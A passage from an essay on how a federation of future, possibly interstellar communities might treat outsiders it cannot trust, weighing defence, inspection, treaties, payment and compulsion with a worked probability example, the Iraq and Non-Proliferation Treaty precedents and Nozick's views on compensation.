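The name comes from the armoured ships of the nineteenth century. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in one day while their shots bounced off its sides. The next day a single Union ironclad, the *Monitor*, fought it to a draw, which the wooden ships had been unable to do despite their courage and numbers.

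A federation can grow more slowly than some outsiders and still be secure, as long as it doesn't fall a whole generation behind them in weapons. Keeping up takes a lot of resources, which is a burden for communities that would rather use them for other things. They could share that burden by developing defences jointly. If an outsider deploys a new generation of weapons before those defences are ready, the federation's rules will matter little.

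### Harmless, but unable to prove it

Iraq in 2003 is a partial example of the last kind of outsider. The United States and its allies invaded largely because they believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to find these weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran. Iraq had invaded two neighbours, so it was hardly harmless, but it didn't have the weapons that were the main reason for the war.

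The eleventh community might have a similar reason for secrecy, because evidence that reassures the ten could also tell an enemy that it is defenceless. It may also fear that inspectors will steal its designs. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 5 per cent of outsiders are dangerous and all of these refuse inspection, while 20 per cent of the harmless ones refuse too. The chance that a community that refuses is dangerous is

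0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21 per cent.

About four out of five such communities are harmless. Whether the ten should leave them alone depends on what a mistake would cost. Let containment cost 3 units and compulsion 30, including the harm to the eleventh community, and assume that compulsion removes the whole danger. The ten would minimise the expected loss by following these thresholds:

| Loss if a dangerous outsider is left alone | Share of the danger that containment removes | Contain if the chance of danger is above | Compel if it is above |
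|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3.3% | Never |
| 100 | 50% | 6% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.06% | 0.54% |

With a 21 per cent chance of danger, containment is best in the first two rows and compulsion in the last two. If the worst an outsider can do is start an ordinary war, the ten can live beside one they don't trust. But if it might destroy everyone, by this reasoning they should invade on very weak evidence, and most of the communities they invade will be innocent. The table also leaves out that this gives every outsider a good reason to arm before the ten arrive.

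Inspection is clearly the best response if both sides can accept it. Inspectors who look only for giant accelerators or large weapons factories learn far less than those who can open every computer. The ten could also let the eleventh community inspect them. It has more reason to worry, since they outnumber it, and it might be hiding its weakness because it fears them.

### Between toleration and compulsion

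A federation that tolerates every community outside it depends entirely on its defences for protection from them. If it coerces those communities instead, it rules people who never consented and starts to resemble a singleton, though it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of one while any community remains independent.

Ten communities could compel one weak outsider as an alliance, without creating a ruler over themselves, and any of them could refuse to take part. But to stand ready to compel every future outsider, they would need a permanent force and somebody to decide when to use it. To the outsider, it makes little difference whether ten governments or one machine gives the order.

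Forethought would avoid the problem by leaving no outsiders ungoverned. It rejects the investor Peter Thiel's vision of space as "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics", and would let nobody go there to govern themselves entirely. It expects people to see the need for this restriction before the first self-copying probes leave, but says that isn't guaranteed.

Someone who boards a ship with a nightwatchman has arguably consented to it, but their descendants haven't, and neither have people who stay behind because they refuse the condition. Nozick's principle might not entitle them to compensation, because if every ship must carry a nightwatchman, nobody is at a disadvantage compared with the normal case. Only groups leaving solely to govern themselves would have a strong claim. This is rather troubling, because it makes a restriction easier to justify when it applies to everyone.

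In several of the cases, strong enough defences give the ten member communities a middle course between tolerating outsiders and compelling them. The members can ignore a quiet community, wait out an expansionist one that has nowhere else to expand, and tolerate one whose intentions they can't verify, because it can't hurt them. But defences don't work against catastrophes that spread across space, and they make things worse for slaves in a well-defended community.

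Inspection by treaty can cover some of the dangers that defence can't. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Nearly all countries have joined, although nobody forced them to. But a state can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Three months might be long enough to respond to a country that still has to build a bomb, but not to a community whose factories double every week, so the ten would need a treaty with a notice period longer than the time it takes to build a weapon.

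The ten could also pay outsiders not to arm, but their own members might then leave to get paid. If each member spends 1 unit a year on common defence and an outsider receives 0.5 for not arming, a member that leaves and doesn't arm gains 1.5. Nozick describes a neighbour who plans an ugly building only so that someone will pay him not to put it up. Whoever pays gets nothing he wouldn't have had if the neighbour didn't exist. Nozick thinks that a person who gives up a dangerous activity may claim compensation for a real disadvantage, but not whatever frightened people would pay him.

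By this reasoning, the ten should replace whatever the outsider gives up. If it wanted weapons for its own safety, they could recognise its territory, promise to defend it and open their courts to it. This would also close the gap in the compact's second rule, and members would gain nothing by leaving because they already have these guarantees. Forethought similarly links national sovereignty on Earth after AGI arrives to other countries feeling less need to race for AGI. An outsider would still have to trust ten stronger neighbours to keep their promise, so the guarantee would be more convincing if they made it hard to revoke.

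Payment is a poor way to free residents whom a community refuses to release, because buying each slave's freedom gives the owners a reason to acquire more. A community that can copy digital minds could create a million new captives in an afternoon and demand a ransom for each. Defence, treaties and payment therefore do almost nothing about a closed, well-defended community that is cruel only to its own residents. Unless its rulers change their minds, only an enforcer that was inside the community from the beginning could protect them.
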